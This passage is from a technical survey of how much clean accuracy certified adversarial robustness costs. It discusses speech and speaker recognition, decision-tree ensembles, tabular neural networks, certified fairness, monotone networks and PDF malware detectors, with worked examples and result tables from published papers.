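| Transformer, noise filter and ROVER | – | 8.1 | 15 |

Adding noise without retraining ruined DeepSpeech2's transcriptions. One more pass through the training data with added noise removed most of the errors, and ROVER with 16 copies lowered the error rate by several more points. At σ = 0.02, the defended model's error rate was 2.3 points higher than without noise. At σ = 0.01, it was slightly lower than without noise, but on the first 100 recordings, which Olivier and Raj used to test attacks, it rose from 8% to 11%, so it is unclear whether the weaker noise reduces accuracy.

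Olivier and Raj gave the transformer no additional training but used a filter to reduce the noise before transcription. Its error rate rose by 2.4 points at σ = 0.01 and 9.3 points at σ = 0.02. At σ = 0.01, the smoothed transformer still made fewer errors than the smoothed DeepSpeech2, although its error rate rose more relative to its own baseline. At the same noise level, DeepSpeech2 with its full defence had an error rate 3.3 points higher than that of the unsmoothed transformer, the better of the two models. At σ = 0.02, the difference was 6.3 points.

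These error rates are for an empirical defence, which Olivier and Raj tested against attacks. An attack needed a change at 27 dB to make undefended DeepSpeech2 transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice. With the trained defence, it needed a change at 14 dB for σ = 0.01 and 8 dB for σ = 0.02, both loud enough to hear. A better attack might succeed with a quieter change.

Olivier and Raj also prove a certificate, but they do not compute it for any recording. Instead of a choice among sentences, it uses a yes-or-no test of whether the transcription of a noisy copy has a word error rate below some limit k, compared with a given sentence. If the answer is yes with probability at least p, where p > 1/2, it remains yes for more than half of the noisy copies after any change to the recording smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). This is the usual Gaussian radius with two classes. Estimating p with enough confidence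 takes thousands of transcriptions per recording, which they considered impractical for large models.

The certificate would also be far weaker than the attack results suggest. A ten-second recording at 16,000 readings per second has 160,000 readings, so the noise has a length of 400σ. With p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ, which is 45 dB below the noise. Olivier and Raj report a signal-to-noise ratio of 7 to 11 dB for their stronger noise on most recordings. (One passage of the paper gives σ as 0.1 and 0.2 instead of the 0.01 and 0.02 in its tables.) The certificate would then cover only changes with a signal-to-noise ratio above roughly 52 to 56 dB, which are at most about 1/150 the size of the 8 dB change the attack needed.

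The proof covers single noisy transcriptions, while the low error rates come from ROVER's vote over 16 of them. One could certify the noise filter, the recogniser and the vote together as a single random system. But an attacker's change would then shift all 16 noisy copies, which multiplies its total ℓ2 length by √16 = 4. For the same p, the certified radius would be a quarter as large, so voting would have to raise p enough to make up for this.

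### Recognising speakers

A speaker recognition system converts a recording into an embedding, a vector that serves as a voiceprint. It stores each enrolled speaker's average voiceprint and identifies the speaker in a new recording by finding the closest stored average. New speakers can enrol without retraining the model, so the system has no fixed list of classes to vote on.

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, therefore average the voiceprints of many noisy copies instead of counting votes. Let d be the distance from this average to the boundary between the two closest speakers, with voiceprints scaled to length 1. The certified radius is

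R = σΦ⁻¹(½ + d/2).

With d = 0.5, the radius is 0.67σ. Even if two speakers have voiceprints at right angles and the noise doesn't move the average, d is only 0.71 and the radius is 1.05σ. A class vote can reach a radius of 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. Korzh and colleagues also found that ordinary smoothing gave larger radii when they fixed the list of speakers.

The paper tests two publicly available models on VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity recordings, using 1,118 enrolled speakers and three-second recordings. Without smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN identified 95.0% of recordings correctly and Pyannote 88.3%. The paper plots certified accuracy without listing the values and gives no smoothed identification accuracy at radius zero, so it too leaves out how much clean accuracy each model loses to smoothing.

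The closest substitute is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the decision threshold where a system accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine speakers. Smoothing raised it from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote. These increases are small in absolute terms, but ECAPA-TDNN's error rate more than doubled.

The certified changes are again tiny. With the default noise (σ = 0.01), the plots extend to a radius of about 0.004 or 0.005. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, a radius of 0.004 corresponds to an SNR of about 69 dB. Stronger noise gave larger radii but lower accuracy. Longer recordings improved the results up to a point.

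One problem with the certificates themselves is that the formula uses only the two closest speakers, which can make the radius too large. Suppose voiceprints have two coordinates, with the correct speaker at (1, 0), a similar speaker at (0.94, −0.34) and a very different one at (−1, 0). If the average voiceprint is (0.1, 0.3), the similar speaker is the runner-up and the formula gives a radius of 0.40σ. But the average is closer to the boundary with the very different speaker, for whom the formula gives only 0.13σ. A valid certificate needs the smallest radius over all enrolled speakers.

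The other problem is that the certificate guarantees little confidence. Korzh and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.001 for each estimate and need a separate estimate for every enrolled speaker, plus one for the radius. By their formula, the bound on the overall error probability is 1 − 0.999¹¹¹⁹, or 67%. Allowing about one error in a million per estimate would lower the bound to 0.1%. They found that this setting hardly affected the certified radii, so the stricter limit should reduce them very little.

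*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) applied smoothing certificates to speaker identification. It reports higher certified accuracy when a robust classifier first determines the speaker's gender, which narrows the set of possible speakers.

Speaker models may tolerate much stronger noise than Korzh and colleagues used. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) tested a network that identified 40 LibriSpeech speakers with 100% accuracy on 1,283 clean recordings. With noise of σ = 0.2, accuracy fell to 87.3%. Fine-tuning the last two layers on noisy speech raised it to 97.0%, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 98.0%. At σ = 0.4, the fully fine-tuned network was still 92.5% accurate.

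Joshi and colleagues tested an empirical defence, using a single noisy copy per recording and computing no certificates, but their results suggest how much accuracy might be lost with certification. The test recordings last about 3.7 seconds on average, and at σ = 0.2 a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would give a radius of 0.64. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, as Olivier and Raj's noise levels suggest for LibriSpeech, a perturbation of that size would be about 26 dB quieter than the speech, close to the limit of what people can hear. Accuracy would fall by around 2 points. However, this estimate is for only 40 speakers, each with about four minutes of enrolment speech, and many recordings might fall short of a unanimous vote.

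### Bounds for recurrent networks

Deterministic bounds have been used less in audio. Olivier and Raj note that these bounds depend heavily on a network's architecture and are hard to adapt to speech recognisers, which often use recurrent layers. As with text LSTMs, the bounds can widen at every step, and a recording has many steps. Park and colleagues' pipeline produces a new set of log-mel features every 10 milliseconds, so a recurrent network would take about 100 steps to process a one-second keyword.

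Ryou and colleagues (2021) developed tighter linear bounds for recurrent networks and applied them to speech classifiers. They also bounded the preprocessing steps, so their certificates cover changes to the waveform rather than to the features. Cert-RNN, also from 2021, is another verification method that computes bounds for recurrent networks. Both methods can check a network after ordinary training, which leaves its clean accuracy unchanged. No one appears to have measured how much accuracy a speech network loses when it is trained for such bounds, as Jia and colleagues did with text models.

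Other audio tasks have no certificate at all. Korzh and colleagues' method does not apply to speaker verification, which voice-based logins rely on to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. They expect the method to extend to diarization, which divides a conversation by speaker, but did not test this. The method also offers no protection against deepfakes, because a cloned voice is a new recording rather than a small change to an existing one.

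## What does certification cost decision-tree ensembles on tabular data?

Tabular data has one row per record, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and one column per feature, such as age or income. Ensembles of decision trees are among the most accurate models for such data. Their worst case is much easier to compute than a neural network's, so users can certify them without going back to a small or outdated model, as interval bounds required for text.

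A decision tree sends a record through a series of tests, such as whether income is at least 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, until it reaches a leaf with a score. A stump is a tree with a single test. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees, and with two classes the sign of the total gives the prediction. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each chosen to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

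### The exact worst case for stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who may change every feature by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ ball. Each stump tests only one feature, so they group the stumps by feature. Let F_k be the sum of all stumps that test feature k, and count positive scores as evidence for the correct class. The lowest total that the attacker can reach is

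Σ_k min F_k(x_k + δ_k), with each |δ_k| ≤ ε.

Here the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minima, because the attacker can move each feature to its own worst value without affecting the others. Usually the minimum of a sum is higher, because no single input reaches all of the minima at once. Each F_k is also constant between neighbouring thresholds, so the certifier only needs to check one value in each interval that the attacker can reach.

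Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 0.50 and a debt of 0.30, and ε = 0.1. The ensemble has three stumps:

1. The first adds 2 if income is at least 0.45, and −1 otherwise.
2. The second adds −1 if income is at least 0.55, and 1 otherwise.
3. The third adds 1.5 if debt is below 0.35, and 0.5 otherwise.

The applicant's score is 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5. The attacker can set income anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. In that range, the first two stumps together give 0 below 0.45, 3 between the thresholds and 1 from 0.55 upwards. The minimum is therefore 0 for income and 0.5 for debt, so the worst total is 0.5. This is above zero, which proves that no permitted change alters the prediction. If the worst total were zero or less, the same calculation would yield a successful attack, so the method always gives a definite answer. With T stumps, the computing time grows only slightly faster than T.

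### A looser bound for deeper trees

A deeper tree tests several features, so the total no longer splits into one part per feature, and finding the exact minimum for an ensemble of such trees is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein instead add up the lowest leaf value that the attacker can reach in each tree. This sum is a valid lower bound, but it can combine leaves that no single input reaches. In the example above, treating each stump as a separate tree gives −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which includes leaves that require income to be both below 0.45 and at least 0.55, so the certificate fails even though the prediction is robust.

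The bound was close to exact for ensembles trained to be robust. On eight two-class datasets, the share of records it certified was at most half a percentage point below an exact solver's. For normally trained trees on a diabetes dataset, the difference was 6.5 points. The bound is also far faster to compute. For the largest model, which distinguishes all ten MNIST digits, it took 4.6 seconds for the whole test set, while the exact solver took 5.5 days.

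Both calculations are fast enough to use during training. Each time Andriushchenko and Hein add a stump or tree, they choose its thresholds and scores to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the ordinary loss. This discourages thresholds that lie within ε of many records, because the attacker could push those records across them.

### The loss from provable training

The table compares normal and provable training for stumps and for trees up to four tests deep. The Breast Cancer, Diabetes and cod-rna (RNA sequences) datasets are tabular. The others are pairs of image classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST, photographs of clothing) and a collection of German traffic signs (GTS). All features range from 0 to 1. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column gives the certified accuracy of the provably trained trees, as computed by the exact solver.

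| Data | ε | Stumps, normal | Stumps, provable | Trees, normal | Trees, provable | Trees, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.3 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 64.3 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 95.3 | 88.8 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 78.7 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
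| FMNIST-Shoes | 0.1 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 98.3 | 96.4 | 92.0 |
| GTS 100 vs. roadworks | 8/255 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 95.3 |
| GTS 30 vs. 70 | 8/255 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 79.1 |

For trees, the results range from a gain of 0.4 points of accuracy to a loss of 4.6. Stumps lose between 0.2 and 6.5 points. Two of the three tabular results are very imprecise because the test sets are small. Breast Cancer has 137 test rows, so each row changes accuracy by 0.73 points, and Diabetes has 154, so each changes it by 0.65. The largest loss for trees, on Diabetes, is therefore a net difference of seven people.

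Cod-rna provides the only precise measurement on tabular data, because its test set has 271,617 rows. Provable training lowered clean accuracy there by 3.3 points for trees with up to two successive tests, 3.5 points with up to four and 3.4 points with up to eight. The loss therefore hardly depends on depth once a tree can combine features, but it is almost twice as large for stumps. In all these cases, ε was only 2.5% of each feature's range.

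The accuracy losses on MNIST are much smaller, even at twelve times that radius. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 still separates the two values after a change of 0.3. Andriushchenko and Hein found that the provably trained trees placed almost all their thresholds in this range, while normal training often placed them close to 0 or 1. Moving a threshold has little effect on accuracy when few records lie near it, but continuous measurements rarely have such a gap.

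In the full Diabetes dataset, 500 of 768 people do not have the disease, so a model that always predicts "no diabetes" has a certified accuracy of about 65% at any radius. The provably trained trees are no better, at 64.3%, while the stumps are slightly better, at 68.2%.

### Provable and adversarial training

Andriushchenko and Hein also tried adversarial training, with equal shares of ordinary and attacked records. Provable training gave trees higher robust accuracy on all eight datasets and higher clean accuracy on five. On cod-rna, the provably trained trees had 93.1% clean and 78.7% robust accuracy, compared with 89.1% and 75.2% after adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Hein cite work on neural networks with the opposite result, in which adversarial training usually gives better clean accuracy and better accuracy under attack.

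Andriushchenko and Hein explain that their bound on the worst-case loss is nearly exact and takes little computation to minimise, whereas an attack can underestimate that loss. For most neural networks, the available bounds are much looser. However, the attack in this comparison was a simple ten-step random search, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. Andriushchenko and Hein also suggest that adversarial training may not suit models built in stages, because boosting never revises its earlier trees.

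### Exact smoothing of stumps

The exact sum for stumps requires an attacker who can change every feature by the full ε. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, all features share one budget, so the attacker usually cannot reach every minimum at once. Horváth and colleagues handle these limits with randomized smoothing, but compute the vote exactly instead of sampling it.

They add independent noise to each feature, so the contributions of different features are independent as well. The noise distribution gives the probability that a feature falls on either side of each threshold. Suppose an ensemble averages two stumps and predicts class 1 if the average exceeds 0.5. The first stump returns 0.8 with probability 0.9 and 0.4 otherwise, and the second returns 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 otherwise. The average is then

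- 0.75 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63,
- 0.55 with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34,
- 0.35 with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

The ensemble therefore predicts class 1 with probability 0.97, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.47 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. Each additional stump doubles the number of combinations, but many combinations have the same total, as two do here. Horváth and colleagues keep the calculation short by rounding the scores to hundredths, adding one feature at a time and storing one probability per total.

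Computing the votes exactly mainly improves the certificates. On MNIST 1 vs. 5 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 2.16 with exact votes and 1.63 when the same ensemble's votes were estimated from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 96.0% and 95.9%. The exact method also never abstains because of sampling error, and it took less than a millisecond per image.

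The stumps still have to be trained for the noise. Horváth and colleagues choose thresholds and scores that fit the distribution of noisy records. On Breast Cancer with σ = 1, stumps trained this way reached 100% clean accuracy, whereas stumps trained on unaltered records assigned almost every record to the same class after smoothing and classified only 26.3% correctly.

The next table gives their boosted results for ℓ1 changes, in per cent.

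| Data | ℓ1 radius | Standard training, clean | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 1.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 83.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 72.1 |
| FMNIST-Shoes | 0.5 | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 1.0 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1.0 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 94.1 |

The smoothed model is more accurate than the baseline on four of the five datasets, but these gains are weak evidence that smoothing improves accuracy. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 137 rows for Breast Cancer and 154 for Diabetes. At those sizes, the smoothed model classifies one more patient correctly on Breast Cancer and five more on Diabetes. Horváth and colleagues also chose the noise level and boosting settings separately for each dataset, which could easily account for a difference of a few rows.

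The baseline was trained with a different method, from the software library scikit-learn, so the differences are not accuracy losses for the same model. It is also fairly weak on some image datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein's normally trained stumps reached 98.3% on MNIST 2 vs. 6 and 97.6% on FMNIST-Shoes. The smoothed stumps score 1.7 and 10.4 points lower than these, whereas they score 0.6 points higher and 7.8 points lower than the scikit-learn baseline.

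Noise explains little of the large accuracy loss on FMNIST-Shoes. A loss caused by noise should grow as noise increases, but without boosting, clean accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 85.8% as the noise limit λ rose from 0.5 to 16. The loss more likely comes from the restricted form of the ensemble, which before boosting has at most one stump per pixel and weights all stumps equally. Boosting raised accuracy to 87.2% for ℓ1 changes and 91.0% for ℓ2.

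Horváth and colleagues trained with uniform noise between −λ and λ on pixels that run from 0 to 1. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, raising λ from 0.5 to 16 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 5 from zero to 82.7%. They found that training with such noise places thresholds outside the original pixel range. With λ = 2 and a threshold of 2, for example, a noisy black pixel (0) never exceeds the threshold, while a noisy white pixel (1) does so a quarter of the time. Over several hundred pixels, these small differences are enough to separate the classes, and the exact calculation uses them without sampling error. Gaussian noise does not allow such a clean separation, and large values of σ reduced accuracy.

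Some of the certified accuracies are probably little better than those of a model that always predicts the same class. The stumps that collapsed on Breast Cancer had 25.5% certified accuracy at every other radius reported, which suggests that one class makes up about a quarter of the test set. Always predicting the other class would then give 74.5% certified accuracy at any radius. Without boosting, the smoothed stumps had 75.2% certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.7, which is only one more patient. Boosting raised this to 82.5%.

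### Categorical features

Many tables also contain categorical features, such as occupation, whose values have no natural distance between them. Horváth and colleagues let the attacker change a limited number of these features to any other value and move the numerical ones within an ℓ2 radius. They add noise only to the numerical features. For the categorical ones, they calculate how far changing each could lower the average score, add up the largest of these effects and require the noisy average to exceed 0.5 by that total.

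To limit the effect of changing a category, a categorical stump may return only 0.375 or 0.625. In an ensemble of 14 stumps, changing one category then moves the average by at most 0.25/14, or about 0.018. Allowing other scores slightly improved clean accuracy but made worst-case performance much worse.

They tested the method on Adult (census records, classed by income above or below $50,000) and Credit (loan applicants, classed by high or low risk of default). Because the classes are unequal in size, they report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. The first four columns of figures in the table cover changes to categorical features only, and the last covers changes to numerical features only.

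| Data and features used | No changes | 1 category | 2 categories | 3 categories | ℓ2 radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, all | 77.5 | 66.0 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Adult, numerical only | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 27.4 |
| Adult, categorical only | 76.6 | 57.4 | 33.5 | 8.9 | 76.6 |
| Credit, all | 74.1 | 52.7 | 29.3 | 13.6 | 59.7 |
| Credit, numerical only | 56.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 17.7 |
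| Credit, categorical only | 70.7 | 48.2 | 26.4 | 7.8 | 70.7 |

A model that ignores a feature is immune to any change in it, so the simplest defence is to drop the features that an attacker can alter. Dropping the categorical features lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on Adult and 18.0 on Credit. Dropping the numerical features lowers it by 0.9 and 3.4 points, and the resulting model is more robust to numerical changes than the certified model with all features. The joint certificate is most useful against an attacker who can change both kinds of feature, but with two altered categorical features it is barely better than giving the same answer for every input on Adult and much worse on Credit.

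The Credit figures depend heavily on which applicants are in the test set. Averaged over five splits of the data, the model with all features had 65.3% balanced accuracy instead of 74.1%, and dropping the categories lowered it by 5.9 points instead of 18.0. On Adult, the decrease was 3.6 points.

The choice of measure matters even more. Over the same five splits, dropping the categories raised ordinary accuracy from 70.0% to 74.2% on Adult and from 59.3% to 63.7% on Credit. Always predicting the most common class would beat all four figures, with roughly 75% on Adult and 70% on Credit. These comparisons are all between certified models, so they do not show how much accuracy an ordinary ensemble would lose.

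### Later methods for robust trees

More recently, researchers have mostly tried to make training or verification faster. GROOT (Vos and Verwer, 2021) changes the rule for choosing each test in a tree to account for records an attacker could push across the threshold. Evaluating a possible threshold takes constant time, and the rule works for single trees and for random forests, which combine many independently trained trees.

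Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, instead restrict the ensemble so that exact verification becomes easy. If an attacker can change a feature by up to k, they require thresholds on that feature in different trees to be more than 2k apart. No record's value for that feature can then be within k of thresholds in two different trees, so attacks on different trees never conflict. To verify a majority vote, they find the smallest successful attack on each tree and check whether attacks on more than half of the trees can be combined within the attacker's limit. This takes seconds, even for ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits.

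The restriction limits how often the ensemble can use its best features. On a feature that runs from 0 to 1, k = 0.05 allows at most ten trees to have a threshold in that range, and k = 0.3 allows at most two. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees in their ordinary random forests broke the rule, because important features appeared in many trees with the same thresholds. Their training algorithm therefore picks the trees that conflict least and moves the remaining thresholds apart, which makes the individual tests less accurate. They describe the resulting loss of clean accuracy as acceptable.

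*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several of these training methods on six datasets, including Adult, credit records and fraud detection. GROOT forests and the earlier robust forests of Chen and colleagues gave the best clean and robust accuracy for their training time. The models that performed well after short training typically took a long time to verify. The paper also states that robust models typically have lower clean accuracy than normally trained ones, and it does not treat trees as an exception.

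### Is robustness free for trees?

Certified trees clearly lose accuracy on the large cod-rna test set. Smoothed stumps beat their baselines, and provably trained trees matched theirs on Breast Cancer, but the tabular gains amount to a handful of patients, too few to show that certification leaves accuracy intact.

The choice of radius also keeps the measured losses low. For Diabetes and cod-rna, Andriushchenko and Hein used smaller radii than Chen and colleagues so that robust models would have test error comparable to that of normal models. When they varied the radius ε on three datasets, clean accuracy fell as ε grew, except for a slight gain on FMNIST-Shoes over part of the range. A small loss at the published radius is therefore weak evidence of the loss at a radius that matches a real attacker.

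For each dataset, Gerlach and colleagues instead chose the radius at which attacks would succeed on about 10% of the records that an ordinary random forest classified correctly. A forest with 90% clean accuracy would then have about 81% robust accuracy without special training. Exact solvers can verify tree ensembles of moderate size, so a user could keep the ordinary forest and certify these predictions without losing any clean accuracy.

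Normally trained trees can be certified almost as often as provably trained ones. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments on traffic signs (GTS 100 vs. roadworks), the exact solver certified 94.0% of images for normally trained trees and 95.3% after provable training, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. At larger radii, normally trained trees are no longer a substitute. On Breast Cancer with ε = 0.3, the solver certified 19.0% of patients for normally trained trees, compared with 93.4% after provable training.

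## What does certification cost neural networks on tabular and malware data?

A decision tree compares one column at a time with a threshold, so it works equally well whether the table records income in dollars or thousands of dollars. A neural network adds weighted columns together, and its accuracy and certificates depend on how the columns are scaled. This makes accuracy losses on tabular data hard to compare, even between networks of the same size.

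### What a radius means in a table

Every pixel in an image has the same unit and range, but the columns of a tabular dataset rarely do. Suppose a credit dataset has three columns: yearly income, from $0 to $200,000 with a standard deviation of $30,000; age, from 18 to 78 with a standard deviation of 12 years; and number of open loans, from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The table shows how much an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 lets each column change under three ways of scaling.

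| Scaling | Income | Age | Open loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.10 | 0.1 years | no change |
| Each range mapped to 0–1 | $20,000 | 6 years | 1 loan |
| Divided by the standard deviation | $3,000 | 1.2 years | no change |

A single applicant with an income of $2 million would make the income range ten times as wide. If ranges are mapped to 0–1, the same radius would then cover changes of up to $200,000 in every applicant's income.

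Scaling also can't rule out impossible changes. An applicant can close a loan but can't become younger, and someone aged 20 can't have worked for 15 years. A certificate that covers impossible rows is still valid, but the model has to be trained to be robust on those rows too, which may lower its accuracy for no benefit.

Categories cause a different problem because networks usually store them as one column per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, point out that a radius of 0.3 turns (1, 0, 0) into at most (0.7, 0.3, 0), which still represents the first category, but a radius of 0.9 allows (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which represents no category. Their certificates use 0/1 variables that must add up to 1, which allows only real categories.

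### Certified individual fairness

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people alike. Ruoss and colleagues certify this as a form of robustness, where a person's perturbation set contains everyone similar to them under a given rule. One of their rules allows any change to a sensitive category, such as gender or race, and a change of up to 0.3 standard deviations in every numerical column. In the Adult census dataset, 0.3 standard deviations of age is about four years.

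One method for certifying fairness splits the model between two parties. A data producer trains a small network, the encoder, to turn each person's record into 20 numbers, with similar people close together. A solver then finds the largest distance ε between a person's numbers and those of anyone similar. The data consumer, who trains a classifier on the encoder's output, only has to prove that the classifier's decision stays the same within ε of the person's numbers. The consumer does not need to know the fairness rule, but some fair decisions go uncertified because the box of radius ε also contains points that correspond to no similar person.

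The next table gives results, in per cent, for the rule above. Normal training uses the same kind of encoder without the fairness term in its loss. The other datasets concern reoffending (COMPAS), violent crime in US communities (Crime), loan risk (German Credit), patient mortality (Health) and bar exam results (Law School).

| Data | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, fair | Balanced accuracy, normal | Balanced accuracy, fair | Certified, normal | Certified, fair |
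|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3 | 81.3 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 47.5 | 97.6 |
| COMPAS | 65.6 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 75.6 |
| Crime | 84.4 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 81.7 | 6.2 | 63.3 |
| German Credit | 76.0 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 49.8 | 68.0 | 95.5 |
| Health | 80.7 | 80.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 24.7 | 97.3 |
| Law School | 84.4 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 11.6 | 28.9 |

The certified share includes wrong decisions, so it is not certified accuracy. On Adult it exceeds the model's accuracy by 16 points.

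The Health dataset provides the best evidence that certification can require little loss of accuracy. On its test set of 43,683 patients, fair training raised the certified share by almost 73 points, while accuracy did not fall and balanced accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On Adult, which also has a large test set (15,060 people), accuracy fell by 2.0 points and balanced accuracy by 3.9 points.

On German Credit, the fair model loses 6 points of accuracy, and its balanced accuracy of 49.8% is no better than chance. Always answering "good" would be more accurate, since 71% of the 200 test applicants are good risks. Ruoss and colleagues found that giving the fairness term too much weight makes a classifier predict the most common class for everyone, which is perfectly fair by this definition. They used the same weight for every rule on this dataset, so a lower one might have preserved more accuracy.

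When only the sensitive category could change, accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.7 points, and the certified share was at least 99.8% on every dataset except Law School, where it was 51.1%. Deleting the sensitive columns would also certify everyone under this rule, so the comparison with normal training doesn't show that certified training is worthwhile here. The method is more useful when numerical columns can change too.

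For an encoder with 200 hidden neurons instead of 20, and with only numerical changes allowed, an exact solver certified 92.6% of people in the Adult dataset, taking 31.9 seconds per person. A looser bound certified 91.4% in about a second per person. The model's accuracy was 82.8%.

### Monotone networks

Sometimes the direction of a change matters more than its size. A lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, build this guarantee into a network with a Lipschitz limit. Their score is

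f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the columns that should only help),

where g is a network whose output changes by at most λ per unit of ℓ1 change in its input. The slope of g in any column therefore lies between −λ and λ. Adding λ moves the slopes of the chosen columns to between 0 and 2λ, so the score can never fall as those columns rise. If λ = 1 and g falls by 0.4 per unit of income, f rises by 0.6.

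The same limit also gives an ordinary certificate. No slope of f exceeds 2λ in size, so a decision based on the sign of f cannot change within an ℓ1 radius of |f|/(2λ). With λ = 1 and a score of 1.5, the radius is 0.75. Increases in the chosen columns alone cannot reverse an approval, however large they are.

Nolte and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort to avoid restricting the network more than necessary. GroupSort sorts the values of neighbouring units, which preserves every slope. Networks with ReLU tend to lose slope from layer to layer, and with tightly limited weights they can't even reproduce the function |x|.

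Nolte and colleagues' networks did at least as well as earlier monotone models on most of the tasks they tried. On COMPAS, their network reached 69.3% accuracy with 37 parameters, compared with 68.8% for a certified monotone network with 23,112. On loan defaults, accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 65.2%. These results don't show how much accuracy the same model loses when certified, because every model compared is monotone and Nolte and colleagues report no certified radii. Ruoss and colleagues report 65.6% for a normally trained network on COMPAS, but that figure can't serve as a baseline because they used fewer records.

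The LHCb experiment at CERN uses the architecture to decide which particle collisions to record. In a simplified version with two inputs, an unrestricted network rejected some particles that had travelled unusually far, although these are often the interesting ones. The monotone models selected long-lived particles at a nearly uniform rate but found a few per cent fewer of the wanted particles overall. Nolte and colleagues consider this loss worthwhile because the experiment is meant to find phenomena missing from the training data.

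### False alarms in malware detection

Accuracy is a poor measure for a malware detector because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that the detector flags, matters more. If a mail filter scans a million harmless PDFs a day, a rate of 0.07% means 700 false alarms and a rate of 0.56% means 5,600.

These rates before and after certified training come from *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who trained robust forests. Their network reads 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the file's tree of objects. Ordinary distances suit these features badly, because inserting pages can change 1,195 of them and altering the metadata changes at most 4, yet both are easy for an attacker. Chen, Wang and colleagues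 therefore measure distance by counting the branches directly below the root that differ between two files. Changing one branch is a distance of 1, however much the attacker adds to it or removes from it.

They trained networks with two hidden layers on the sum of the ordinary and worst-case losses, using a version of interval bounds that tracks shared inputs. The table gives the results in per cent. The last three columns show the share of malicious test files that the network provably still detects after any deletion in one branch, any insertion in one branch, or any insertion anywhere.

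| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Deletion, one branch | Insertion, one branch | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.95 | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion, one branch | 99.84 | 0.33 | 99.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion, one branch | 99.72 | 0.59 | 46.43 | 99.77 | 0 |
| Both | 99.74 | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 0 |
| Both, plus insertion anywhere | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 88.99 |

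Training for both one-branch properties lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points but raised the false positive rate to eight times the original. Protection against insertions anywhere raised it to 27 times the original. These ratios are rough because the three rates correspond to just 2, 15 and 51 of the 2,698 harmless files in the test set, but the increase is too large to be chance.

The certificates cover only malicious files, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% in the last three columns. Attackers change malware to resemble ordinary documents, so a detector that has to withstand more of these changes will also mistake more harmless files for malware. Chen and colleagues cite earlier adversarial training that raised the false positive rate on PDFs to as much as 85%. They kept their own rate low by choosing a narrow set of changes to defend against.

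That narrow set also limits the protection. An evolutionary search that could make unlimited changes eventually evaded the network trained for both one-branch properties with every file it tried. It had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the normally trained network.

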